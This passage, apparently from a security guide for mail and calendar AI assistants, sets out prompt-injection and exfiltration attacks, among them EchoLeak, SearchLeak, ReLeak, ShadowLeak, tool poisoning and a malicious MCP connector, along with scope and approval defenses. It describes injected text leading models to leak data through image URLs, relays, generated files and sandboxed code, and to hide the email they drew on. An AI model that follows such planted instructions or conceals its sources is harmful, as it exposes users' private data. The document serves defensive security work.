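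This is less reassuring than it sounds. Email security companies inspect messages before delivery and usually can't see what an assistant does with them afterward. A slanted summary also leaves no trace that an investigator would notice. On the other hand, the companies that publish these reports sell protection against the threat, so they have a strong incentive to publicize a successful attack. The reports so far show that criminals are trying this, but there is very little evidence of how often it works.

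### What a read tool should return

Four changes to the read tool could keep some of this text away from the model or warn the model about it. They would have had quite different effects on the attacks above:

| Change | Invitation titles (2025) | Event description (2026) | Hidden text in phishing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return fewer fields | Works only without titles | Works without descriptions | Fails, as a summary needs the body |
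| Leave out unaccepted invitations | Works until the user accepts | Works until the user accepts | No effect |
| Remove hidden text | No effect | No effect | Works if the filter knows the hiding method |
| Label the sender | May help | May help | May help |

**Fewer fields.** In Miggo's attack, the user asked about their schedule. If the question is only whether they are free at 3 p.m., the tool can answer it with times:

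```json
{"busy": [{"start": "2026-12-07T15:00:00",
           "end": "2026-12-07T16:00:00"}]}
```

This result contains no text written by a stranger. A malicious invitation could still make an hour look busy, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the model. The drawback is that the assistant can't tell a budget review from a webinar without another call. To move the meeting with Dana, it needs the guest list and probably the title, and to answer a question about the agenda, it needs the description. The tool can still limit the exposure by returning details for one event at a time. In Dana's case, a first call could have found the event with her address on the guest list without sending the vendor's description to the model.

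It is harder to limit how much of an email the model reads. A tool can list messages by sender and date alone, but the model has to read an email to summarize it. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attack that began this way, with an ordinary-looking email.

**Unaccepted invitations.** Google Calendar records whether the user has accepted an invitation, so a tool can skip pending ones. This would block a stranger who relies on the calendar to add events automatically. But many people attend meetings without clicking "accept", and an assistant that ignores pending invitations could book over a meeting that the user's boss has just proposed. It also couldn't tell the user which invitations still need an answer. A compromise is to return a pending invitation as a block of time with the organizer's address, and leave out the title and description until the user asks about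 it.

An invitation can be unsafe even after a guest has accepted it, because the organizer can still edit the event and the new text then appears on the guest's calendar.

**Hidden text.** Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters before email reaches an AI system. It found four common hiding methods: HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, encoded data, and zero-width characters. Arntz notes that whether the model receives such text depends on how the tool extracts the email. A tool that passes on the raw HTML delivers all of it, while one that extracts only what a mail program would display removes much of it and also lets the user see what the model saw.

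Removing invisible characters can damage legitimate mail. Microsoft (2026) searched email for one group of these characters and got false matches from the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Persian uses a zero-width character in ordinary spelling. Microsoft's search for hidden prompts mostly found phishing emails that used the characters to get past filters, so even a true match doesn't prove that someone was addressing an AI.

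The filter also needs updating whenever attackers find a new way to hide text. Apollo Raines, a developer whom Arntz quotes, thinks every vendor should strip hidden content but calls it "an arms race". Attackers may not need to hide anything, though. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that a fabricated conversation in plain view misled an email summarizer. Miggo's instructions were also in plain view. Stripping is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to write something the user could notice, but a user who has asked for a summary may never open the email.

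A tool can label each item with its origin, for example "from outside the company, no earlier contact". This takes little work, and a well-trained model can use the label to treat the text with suspicion. The label must come from the mail service's own checks, not the visible sender line. Otherwise, the tool could have labeled Barracuda's sample, whose sender and recipient matched, as "internal". Labels also don't protect against messages from a colleague's hijacked account, and in a mailbox full of newsletters and first-time customers, much of the legitimate mail comes from outside the company too.

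Labels are fundamentally limited because they are only more text in the model's input. Training makes the model more likely to follow a label, but it can still follow instructions in the text after it. A stranger can also dispute the label by claiming in the event's title to be a colleague writing from a private account.

The same information is more useful to the host application, whose code runs the same way whatever the email contains. If the label marks an event as coming from an unknown sender, the code can withhold the description or require the user's approval for any later call, without relying on the model to make either decision.

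## How private data leaves without a send tool

Requiring approval for tool calls does not stop private data from leaving through the assistant's answer to the user, because the answer is not a tool call. If the chat window loads an image from an address that the model wrote, displaying the answer sends a request to the server at that address. In 2025, researchers used this to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, even though it could not send an email on its own at the time.

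### An address can carry a message

A web address names a server and then tells that server what the visitor wants. The second part can be almost any text:

```text
https://pictures.example/budget-review-moved-to-thursday
        |______________| |_____________________________|
          which server     text that the server receives
```

A program that requests this picture sends the text to the server, whose owner can read it in a log even if the picture doesn't exist. The program handles the request as a download, but a model that writes the address can copy anything from its input into the second part, such as a login code from an email or the dial-in PIN for Dana's meeting.

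Several ordinary features of an assistant can end in a request like this:

| Feature | What makes the request | When |
|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | The user's browser | As the answer appears |
| Link in a reply | The user's browser | When the user clicks |
| Web search or browsing | The assistant vendor's servers | While the model works |
| File that the assistant creates | A service that processes the file | Possibly after the chat has ended |
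| Code that the assistant runs | The machine that runs the code | While the code runs |

The request forgery flaws in MCP servers were dangerous because a server could reach internal machines. Here the request goes to a public website, so blocking internal addresses doesn't stop it. Data can also leave without a request to any outside address, as when Gemini copied private meetings into a calendar event that the attacker in Miggo's example could see.

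Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He expects the same security problem in any system that combines them. Mail and calendar assistants combine the first two, as with Dana's meeting and the vendor's webinar. Their developers can do little about either, so the means of sending data out is the part they can control most directly.

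The trifecta describes only data theft. An assistant with no way to send data can still delete a meeting or repeat a criminal's payment instructions in a summary.

### EchoLeak: an image relayed by Teams

The security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak on June 11, 2025. The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot searched for relevant material and put the email into the model's input next to internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an image address with private data in it. The employee's browser then requested the image.

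The attack was zero-click because the employee never had to interact with the email, but they did have to ask Copilot a question. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that in Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email. Copilot's search selected passages by topic, without distinguishing a stranger's email from a company document.

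*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines three controls that Microsoft had relied on. One was a classifier meant to detect injected instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email, which read like a business request to a human colleague. Another was a filter meant to remove outside links and images from the answer, but it recognized one notation for them and missed another that the chat window also displayed. A more reliable filter would check the addresses that the page is about to load, however the model wrote them.

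The last control was a content security policy, a web page's list of the servers the browser may contact. Copilot's list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams domain with a preview service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server in a second request that the policy did not cover.

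The email's instructions also kept Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the user saw no sign of what had happened. Copilot's design left source citations to the model, although the host application had retrieved the email and could have listed it.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Aim found it in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the five months Microsoft took were at the very high end for a flaw like this. He said this was partly because the flaw was so new that the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

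EchoLeak's novelty is debatable. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in public use, though the theft happened only in Aim's tests. Willison had already seen a dozen products leak data through links, and he saw no need for Aim's new term, "LLM scope violation". Both accounts are consistent with the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first known attack of this kind to need no click.

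### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

A year later, Copilot leaked data through an image again. *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026), from the data security company Varonis, describes a chain of flaws in the search page of Copilot's enterprise version.

This time the instructions arrived in a link. The search page accepted a query in its URL and passed it to the model as a prompt, so anyone who clicked an attacker's link submitted the attacker's request as if they had typed it. The page could instead have displayed the query and waited for the user to press "search". Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, tools that check links for phishing were unlikely to block it.

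Two controls were meant to keep data in the model's answer from reaching the attacker. Copilot converted web markup in the answer to plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image before the conversion ran. The second control, the content security policy, allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies, so Bing relayed the request much as Teams had in EchoLeak.

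Varonis demonstrated the leak with only the subject line of a single email, but many services put login codes there. Those codes often stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of June 4, rates the flaw "Critical" but scores it at 6.5. The score reflects that the victim has to click and that the attacker can read data but not change it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US vulnerability database, assuming no click was necessary, but The Next Web found a score of 6.5 there, matching Microsoft's. According to Microsoft's record, the company had already fully mitigated the flaw and nobody had exploited it.

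Varonis had used the same kind of link against Copilot's personal version, in an attack called Reprompt that Microsoft fixed in January 2026. The researchers were surprised that this kind of link also worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another Varonis attack chain, CoSnitch, that combined malicious links with Copilot's saved memory.

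### ReLeak: images, files and code

The team behind EchoLeak now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025. On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began with an email that the user didn't need to open. When the user next asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email and the model followed its instructions. The chains differed in how the data left. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches each one to its fix:

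| Way out | What contacted the attacker's server | Severity | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the reply | Bing | No confirmed public score | November 15 |
| Link in a generated file | Microsoft's background file processing | No confirmed public score | November 11 |
| Code interpreter | The code itself | 8.6, Critical | September 17 |

The browser loaded an image, and Bing passed the request on to an outside server. Microsoft should have been familiar with this route. As Antipov notes, SearchLeak had used a similar channel, though it needed a click. Microsoft's injection filter was meant to stop the email before any of this happened, but it failed in all three chains.

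The file route relied on Copilot's newer ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. The model put a link containing private data into such a document, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the request arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, even though nobody had opened the document. A content security policy did not apply to this step because it protects a page in a browser, and no browser was involved. The processing service evidently followed the link without checking whether a person or a model had written it.

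The third route used the code interpreter, which runs short Python programs in a sandbox for tasks such as analyzing a spreadsheet. Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but this isolation failed, so code that the model ran could send data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Customers can also add the interpreter to agents they build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

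Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to fix the interpreter, and roughly three months or more to fix each of the other two. Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published.

Cato's researchers directed AI agents to do part of the searching. The agents wrote test scenarios, analyzed Copilot's refusals, and adjusted the next attempt. Copilot therefore resisted some of the attempts, but how often is unknown. The use of agents also means that looking for other ways to get data out now takes less effort, for Microsoft as well as for attackers.

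### ShadowLeak: requests from the vendor's own servers

OpenAI had a similar problem with Gmail in 2025. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that browses the web, or the user's own inbox, and writes a detailed report, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. *ShadowLeak*, by the network security company Radware, showed that a single email could make Deep Research leak data from the inbox. The email's instructions were in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. The attack worked only if the user had connected Gmail and asked for sources from the web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

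In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the first request came from the user's browser, where a content security policy could at least apply. In ShadowLeak, the data left directly from OpenAI's servers. A company monitoring its own network would have seen only an employee using ChatGPT, so its defenses could not have caught the leak. OpenAI had given one agent access to both the mailbox and the open web, with no effective check on whether its outgoing requests contained text from the mail.

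Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI told Radware about the fix in September. Radware found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025).

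### Why the leaks returned

Faisal attributes the series of Copilot leaks to the product's growth, since each new ability (displaying images, writing files and running code) gave data another way to leave. This explanation works well for the two of the five chains in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak that used generated files and code. The other three used an old channel that had stayed open, an image request relayed by a Microsoft service (Teams in the first chain and Bing in the next two).

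How vendors handle vulnerability reports may be part of the reason. Varonis stresses that SearchLeak needed every one of its flaws to work. A vendor can therefore stop a reported attack by fixing one flaw, while the rest remain for someone to use in another combination. Microsoft has not said publicly which of the flaws it fixed. If it changed only how the search page handled links, for example, Bing would still have fetched outside addresses for the next attacker.

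Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft also began to strip some links and images from incoming external content, which they consider a step in the right direction. The filter removes addresses that a stranger has written out in full, but in these attacks the model completes the harmful address by adding private data to it after the filter has run.

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato blames Copilot's continued failure to reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Gruss made a similar point in 2025, when he told Goldman that the basic design flaw was processing trusted and untrusted data together. He thought the remedy would be either specific controls or a new design that separates the two more clearly.

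In 2025 Microsoft thanked Aim, said it had updated its products before the flaw affected customers, and promised "additional defense-in-depth measures". In its advisory on ReLeak, Microsoft says customers don't need to do anything because the fixes are on its servers.

Both positions can be true, because Microsoft is talking about flaws it has fixed and Cato about ones that may follow. Cato sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits from a gloomy assessment, and three successful chains don't show how often such attacks would work against ordinary users. But its criticism seems fair on outgoing channels. Varonis publicly described the Bing relay on June 15, and by August 20 Cato had reported to Microsoft that a similar relay still worked.

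It is also unclear how reassuring the absence of known attacks is, because a victim would probably notice nothing, or at most an image that failed to load. Microsoft is better placed to find out, since its own services relayed most of these requests and could have logged them. In its record for SearchLeak, Microsoft lists exploitation as "No" without explaining how it checked.

### Closing the ways out

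The general remedies aim to leave a misled model with no way to send anything.

The least disruptive defense is to stop loading remote content automatically. Many mail programs already block remote images because senders use them to find out who has opened a message. An assistant loses even less by blocking them, since an answer about a meeting rarely needs a picture from an outside server. This rule would have blocked EchoLeak's zero-click version, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak chain. It has to take effect before the browser displays any part of the answer, and Varonis recommends cleaning the output then instead of after the model has finished.

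Links are harder to give up because users want to open the documents an answer mentions. A link leaks nothing until somebody clicks it, but EchoLeak worked with a clickable link before Aim found a way to use an image. The chat window could show the full address before opening a link, though few users would spot a login code in a long address. A better design would keep the model from writing addresses at all. In the Dana example, the model could refer to the meeting by its ID, `evt_41`. The host application could then build the link from the calendar's own record, so a stranger's server would never appear in it.

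The same rule has to cover programs outside the chat window. ReLeak's file route worked because a background service followed links that the chat window never loaded. A developer who adds document creation to an assistant needs to check which services will later scan, preview or convert those documents, and whether those services follow any links in them.

If an assistant needs outside addresses, its developers can restrict them to an allow-list. Copilot had one in its content security policy, but it failed because some permitted servers would fetch any address for anyone. Varonis advises companies to look for such servers on their lists. That is difficult for a company the size of Microsoft, which runs many services under a few domains. An entry that covers a whole domain also admits any service added there later, so a list of exact addresses is safer than a list of domains. A page that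 only needs icons and profile pictures, for example, can permit the one service that supplies them and exclude general image search.

An allow-list suits a mail assistant much better than a research agent. Deep Research is useful because it can open hundreds of websites that nobody listed in advance. An agent like that would instead need a rule that tracks whether any part of a web address came from private mail.

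The strictest remedy is to deny network access to tools that handle private data. A code interpreter loses little from this, because adding up the figures in a spreadsheet doesn't require the internet. Microsoft had adopted this design, and ReLeak was possible because the enforcement failed. A vendor can check for such failures by regularly running a test program in the sandbox that tries to reach an outside server and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The vendor can also block the traffic a second time, in the network outside the sandbox.

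Cutting off the untrusted content would also work. SC Media quotes Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar, who recommends that organizations keep external email out of tools like Copilot. This would have stopped the attacks that began with an email, and it may suit an assistant that mainly searches company documents. But it is no more practical for an inbox assistant than Google's advice about unverified sources.

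Some requests need both the mailbox and the web, such as comparing a supplier's emailed quote for office chairs with prices online. The host application could let the model look up prices first, then remove the browsing tool before the model opens the quote. Text from a malicious website could still mislead the model at that stage, but the model could no longer use the browser to send the quote out. This order fails if the model has to read the email to learn which chairs to look up. Some of the email's content must then go into a web search, and the host application has to decide how much. The name of a chair is probably harmless, but the supplier's price may be confidential.

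## Account permissions and third-party connectors

Removing the browsing tool helps only if the host application does it correctly. The mail service separately rejects any call that exceeds the permissions the user granted when connecting the account. Those permissions limit what a manipulated model or a malicious connector can do to the account.

### How a user connects an account

Most connectors get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without receiving the user's password. The user clicks "connect", and the browser opens a Google or Microsoft sign-in page. A consent screen then names the connector and lists the permissions it requests, called scopes, such as read-only mail access. If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the connector with a short-lived code. The connector exchanges this code for an access token, which it attaches to later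 requests.

Microsoft's access tokens last about an hour, but a connector can also request a refresh token and use it to get new ones. Nylas' *Microsoft OAuth scopes for email and calendar* notes that this lets the connector keep its access until the user or the company's administrator revokes it. A connector that someone used to ask one question may therefore still have access to their mailbox months later.

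A third-party MCP server usually involves two tokens. The assistant holds one for the server, and the server holds another for Gmail or Outlook. The user is therefore trusting both the assistant's developer and the server's developer with the mailbox.

### What the scopes allow

These are the main mail permissions that Google offers for Gmail and Microsoft offers through Microsoft Graph, its interface for Microsoft 365 accounts:

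| Scope | What it allows | Tools it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, but no message bodies | List mail by sender and subject |
| `gmail.readonly` | View messages and settings | Search, read, summarize |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail | Send, without seeing the inbox |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail | Draft, send |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently | Almost any mail tool |
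| `https://mail.google.com/` | All of this, plus permanent deletion | Any mail tool |
| `Mail.Read` (Microsoft) | Read mail | Search, read, summarize |
| `Mail.ReadWrite` (Microsoft) | Read, create, change and delete mail, but not send it | Draft, file, delete |
| `Mail.Send` (Microsoft) | Send mail as the user | Send |

The calendar permissions of Google and Microsoft follow a similar pattern:

| Scope | What it allows | Tools it makes possible |
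|---|---|---|
| `calendar.freebusy` | See when the user is busy | Find a free hour |
| `calendar.events.readonly` | View events on all calendars | Answer questions about meetings |
| `calendar.events.owned` | View, create, change and delete events on the user's own calendars | Move, invite, delete |
| `calendar.events` | View and edit events on all calendars | The same, on shared calendars too |
| `Calendars.ReadBasic` (Microsoft) | Read events without bodies or attachments | List meetings by title and time |
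| `Calendars.Read` (Microsoft) | Read events in full | Answer questions about meetings |
| `Calendars.ReadWrite` (Microsoft) | Read, create, change and delete events | Move, invite, delete |

Every Gmail scope that lets a program write drafts also lets it send them. Google's MCP server could not send the draft to Dana, but only because it has no tool for sending. A connector that is offered as draft-only still needs a token that can send, so a bug or a later version could make it send mail without asking the user for permission again. Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending, so its mail service can block a draft-only connector from sending.

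The calendar scopes are also too broad for the Dana request, in which the user wanted to change the time of one event. The `calendar.events.owned` scope lets a connector delete every meeting on the user's own calendars. None of the Gmail scopes limits access to one sender, one label or the past week, so a connector that summarizes newsletters can also read password-reset emails.

Google has narrower permissions for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail and Calendar. One such permission covers only the event that the user opens. It is close to Hardy's capability because the user's click selects the event. This permission doesn't suit a chat assistant that has to find the event first.

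Some narrow scopes would have blocked attacks on real products. A connector limited to `calendar.freebusy` can't receive any text from an invitation. One limited to `Calendars.ReadBasic` wouldn't receive an event's description, where Miggo put its instructions, but would still receive the title, where Nassi and colleagues put theirs.

Connectors don't always request the narrowest scope they could. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* lists the full calendar scope as necessary to create a single event, although `calendar.events` is enough. CData, which sells data connectors, notes that its Google Calendar driver offers only the full scope, even though Google has read-only ones. Google tells developers not to request more access than they need, and its *Restricted scope verification* gives the example of an app that occasionally sends mail and should not ask for access to the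 whole mailbox. Google also reviews apps that request the more sensitive Gmail scopes, and requires a security assessment if they store that data on servers. This review can catch careless developers, but it doesn't affect the emails that later reach the model.

In a company, users may never see a consent screen for the broadest permissions. Microsoft distinguishes delegated access, in which a program acts for a signed-in user, from app-only access, in which it acts by itself. With app-only access, `Calendars.Read` covers the calendars in all mailboxes. An administrator must approve this permission and can restrict it to particular mailboxes. Without that restriction, a malicious invitation to one employee could cause the model to read everyone's meetings.

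### What a token proves

An access token stands for a record like this one, with invented values:

```json
{"user": "user@example.com",
 "app": "Example Assistant",
 "server": "https://mail-connector.example",
 "scopes": ["mail.read", "mail.send"],
 "expires": "2026-12-07T15:40:00"}
```

The permission record shows that the user connected the app and allowed it to read and send mail, perhaps months ago. It does not include what the user just typed or why the model proposed a call.

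Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without server-side authorization logic as a common mistake. The scopes only determine whether the app may send mail at all, so each message still needs a separate authorization decision. The server can't easily make that decision alone because it receives the tool call's arguments and the token but usually not the conversation. The host application has the user's request and can compare the call with it.

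Johann Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Embrace The Red, describes how he first noticed in 2023 that text on a website could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin. He then tried Zapier's plugin, which could read the user's Gmail. When the user asked ChatGPT to open a web page through a third plugin, WebPilot, instructions on the page led the model to fetch the latest email through Zapier and put a summary of it into a web address, which WebPilot then requested. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working example he had seen of private data leaking through ChatGPT's plugins.

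The user had agreed to let ChatGPT read mail through Zapier, so the plugin's permission was valid. But the user had asked only for a web page, and nothing checked whether the request required access to mail. OpenAI's design let the output of one plugin trigger another. Rehberger called this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery", after a web attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request with the user's login attached.

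Zapier responded by requiring confirmation from the signed-in user. The sign-in matters because a misled model might open an ordinary confirmation link itself. Rehberger reported that OpenAI had made no change and hoped it would offer a general solution. He recommended that plugins be unable to invoke each other by default and that users see which plugin will receive which data.

Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that when several MCP servers are connected to the same assistant, text from a compromised server can influence calls to uncompromised ones. Like Rehberger's demonstration two years earlier, ShadowLeak relied on an agent that could use both a mailbox and the web.

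### Connectors that steal mail

A connector can also be malicious itself. The package `postmark-mcp`, published on the public JavaScript registry npm, let an assistant send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. Its author had copied Postmark's real MCP server, and in version 1.0.16 he added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to his own server. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to September 17, 2025, and reports that researchers described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

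Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious line in the Postmark-MCP package, describes the package as having earned its users' trust over 15 clean versions and suggests that this can take months. In this case it took two days from the package's first upload, which was on September 15, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025).

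Koi's estimate of the damage, 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, is also shaky. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that about 300 organizations were using the package, and multiplied by 10 to 50 emails a day for each. Koi calls this a guess. Paubox, which sells secure email, reports 1,643 downloads in total, and a download doesn't necessarily mean that anyone used the package to send mail.

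The missing check was a review of new code before it reached the user's machine. A developer who had fixed the package at version 1.0.15 would not have received the line that added the extra address. A company could also have compared the recipients in its mail logs with those in the assistant's calls. Checking the model's arguments would not have stopped the theft, because the package's own code added the address afterwards, even if the model had proposed the right recipient and the user had read and approved the message. A narrower scope would not have helped either, because the user did want the package to send mail. The author deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies that people had already installed remained.

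A malicious connector can attack through its tool descriptions alone, without hidden code. The model receives the descriptions of all available tools together, so instructions in one connector's description can affect how the model uses another connector's tools, even if the model never calls the tool being described. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* cites a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs that leaked WhatsApp data.

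The developer of a connector can also change a description after the user has approved it. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft's guidance recommends a registry that stores the approved tool definitions and detects any change. Such a registry would not catch a description that was misleading from the start, and it would have missed `postmark-mcp`, where, according to Koi, only the one line of code changed.

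### Public lists of servers

Users often find connectors in public registries. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by the security company OX Security, examined 15,465 listings in five registries and found no review of servers before publication. A review of published code would be incomplete anyway, because a remote server's operator can run code that differs from the public repository.

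The listings contained 5,095 distinct hostnames. About 2.3% of these no longer led to a server, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from any assistant still configured to use the old server. For a mail connector, those requests could contain message text, and the new owner could send back text for the model to read. Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, sent traffic through services that people use to run a server from a personal computer.

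OX also counts 15.6% of the hostnames as outside the United States, but this matters only to companies that restrict where their data may go. The survey did not show that any server was malicious, and OX sells security products. The survey's most useful finding is that users can learn very little from a listing about who runs a server today.

### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol began without any rules on authorization. Dhamsania traces how they developed:

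| Revision | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules; developers chose their own |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to the server they are for |
| November 2025 | A new way for assistants to identify themselves to login services |
| July 2026 | Checks on the identity of the login service; the older way of registering assistants deprecated |

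The authorization changes in the July 28, 2026 revision mainly concern sign-in. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant records which login service it is about to use. If the response names the service that sent it, the assistant must check that name against its record before exchanging the code for a token. This prevents a hostile login service from obtaining a code that an honest one issued. The protection is incomplete because the specification only advises login services to name themselves. If a service doesn't name itself and hasn't advertised that it does, the assistant proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make naming mandatory later.

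Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires an assistant to store its credentials with the identity of the login service that issued them, and never to use them with another login service. The official Python software development kit supported the new revision from the first day, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), but it lacked part of this protection until September.

The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in how the SDK handles sign-in. An application built with the SDK gets the address of its login service from an MCP server. Affected versions did not always check that this address matched the service that issued the application's credentials, so a malicious server could have them sent to an attacker. The credentials included a long-lived secret and the one-time proof that normally makes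 a stolen authorization code useless. The attacker could then get a valid token from the real service. Any user who had to sign in saw the genuine login page.

The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 for connections that run without a person and 6.5 for those that need one. They fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. But for two kinds of unattended connection, the update has no effect until the developer also names the correct login service in the code. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so some developers may still be vulnerable after updating.

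The main change in the July revision was to make the protocol stateless by removing sessions, which had let a server recognize successive requests as part of one connection. A server that needs to remember something, such as an unfinished draft, now gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation could exploit such a handle.

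The title overstates the danger for servers that follow the official guidance. The guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and advises them to store each handle under the user named in the verified token. The handle would then not work for anyone else who obtained it. This check can't prevent a stranger's email from directing the model to the wrong draft in the user's own mailbox, because the handle for that draft belongs to the user.

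### What server developers still have to do

Authorization is still optional in MCP. Kale cites a scan by the internet research company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026, though the figure doesn't show how many required a sign-in.

A server that follows the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules must check the token on every request and reject any token issued for a different server. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server to pass the assistant's token on to a service such as Gmail, for which it must use a separate token. A server that connects many assistants to Gmail under one identity must itself ask the user to approve each new assistant, because Google's sign-in page may remember the user's consent for that identity. Otherwise, consent for one assistant could give a stranger's program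 access to the mailbox.

Developers also choose the scopes of their own servers. The official guidance is to start with low-risk reading permissions and ask for more when a call needs them. If the model proposes to send an email with a token that only allows reading, the server can refuse like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="mail.send"
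```

The assistant then takes the user back to a consent screen. A user who had asked only for a summary would have good reason to be suspicious. This protection works only the first time, because the specification advises assistants to keep earlier permissions when they request new ones. After the user has approved one email, the assistant can use the same token to send others without another consent screen. A server can also remove this protection from the start by not naming the scopes it needs, because the assistant then requests every scope the server advertises.

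The specification lets the required scopes depend on a call's arguments, so a mail server could define one scope for messages to colleagues and another for messages to outside addresses. Most users would not need to grant the scope for outside addresses to an assistant that only arranges internal meetings. Neither Google nor Microsoft offers separate scopes like these for mail.

A company with many connectors can put some of these checks in a gateway, a program that all calls pass through. According to Dhamsania, both Microsoft and the US National Security Agency favor this over relying on each server separately. The July revision makes it easier because each request now carries the tool's name in a header, so the gateway can block `send_message` without reading the request body. The recipient is normally in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can't enforce a rule about outside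 addresses by default. The revision also permits the server's developer to have the recipient copied into a header, which would let the gateway enforce the rule.

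## Asking the user before an action

A gateway can block outside addresses, but it can't determine whether the user wants a particular email sent, so many assistants ask the user before taking a risky action. This is an effective safeguard only if the host application asks the question, shows exactly what will run, and treats the answer as permission for that one call.

### Two calls, stopped and shown

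Suppose the vendor's event description has misled the model, which now proposes the email to `office@stranger.example` instead of the one to Dana. The host application keeps a list of tools that need approval, and `send_message` is on it. It stores the call without running it and builds a question from the stored arguments:

```text
Send this email?

To:           office@stranger.example (you have never written to this address)
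Cc and Bcc:   none
Subject:      Budget review moved
Message:      We are now meeting on Thursday at 3 p.m.
Attachments:  none

[Send]   [Don't send]
```

The user asked for an email to Dana and can see that the address in the confirmation box isn't hers. If they click "Send" anyway, the host application runs the stored call once. If the model then proposes the same email with one word changed, that is a new call, and the application must ask the user again. The model supplied the arguments, but it can't change the rest of the box or click the button.

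An event is harder to show. The call that moved Dana's meeting contained only a start time and the ID `evt_41`, which means nothing to the user. The host application has to look up the event and work out what the call would do:

```text
Move this event?

Event:        Budget review
Now:          Monday, December 7, 3 p.m.
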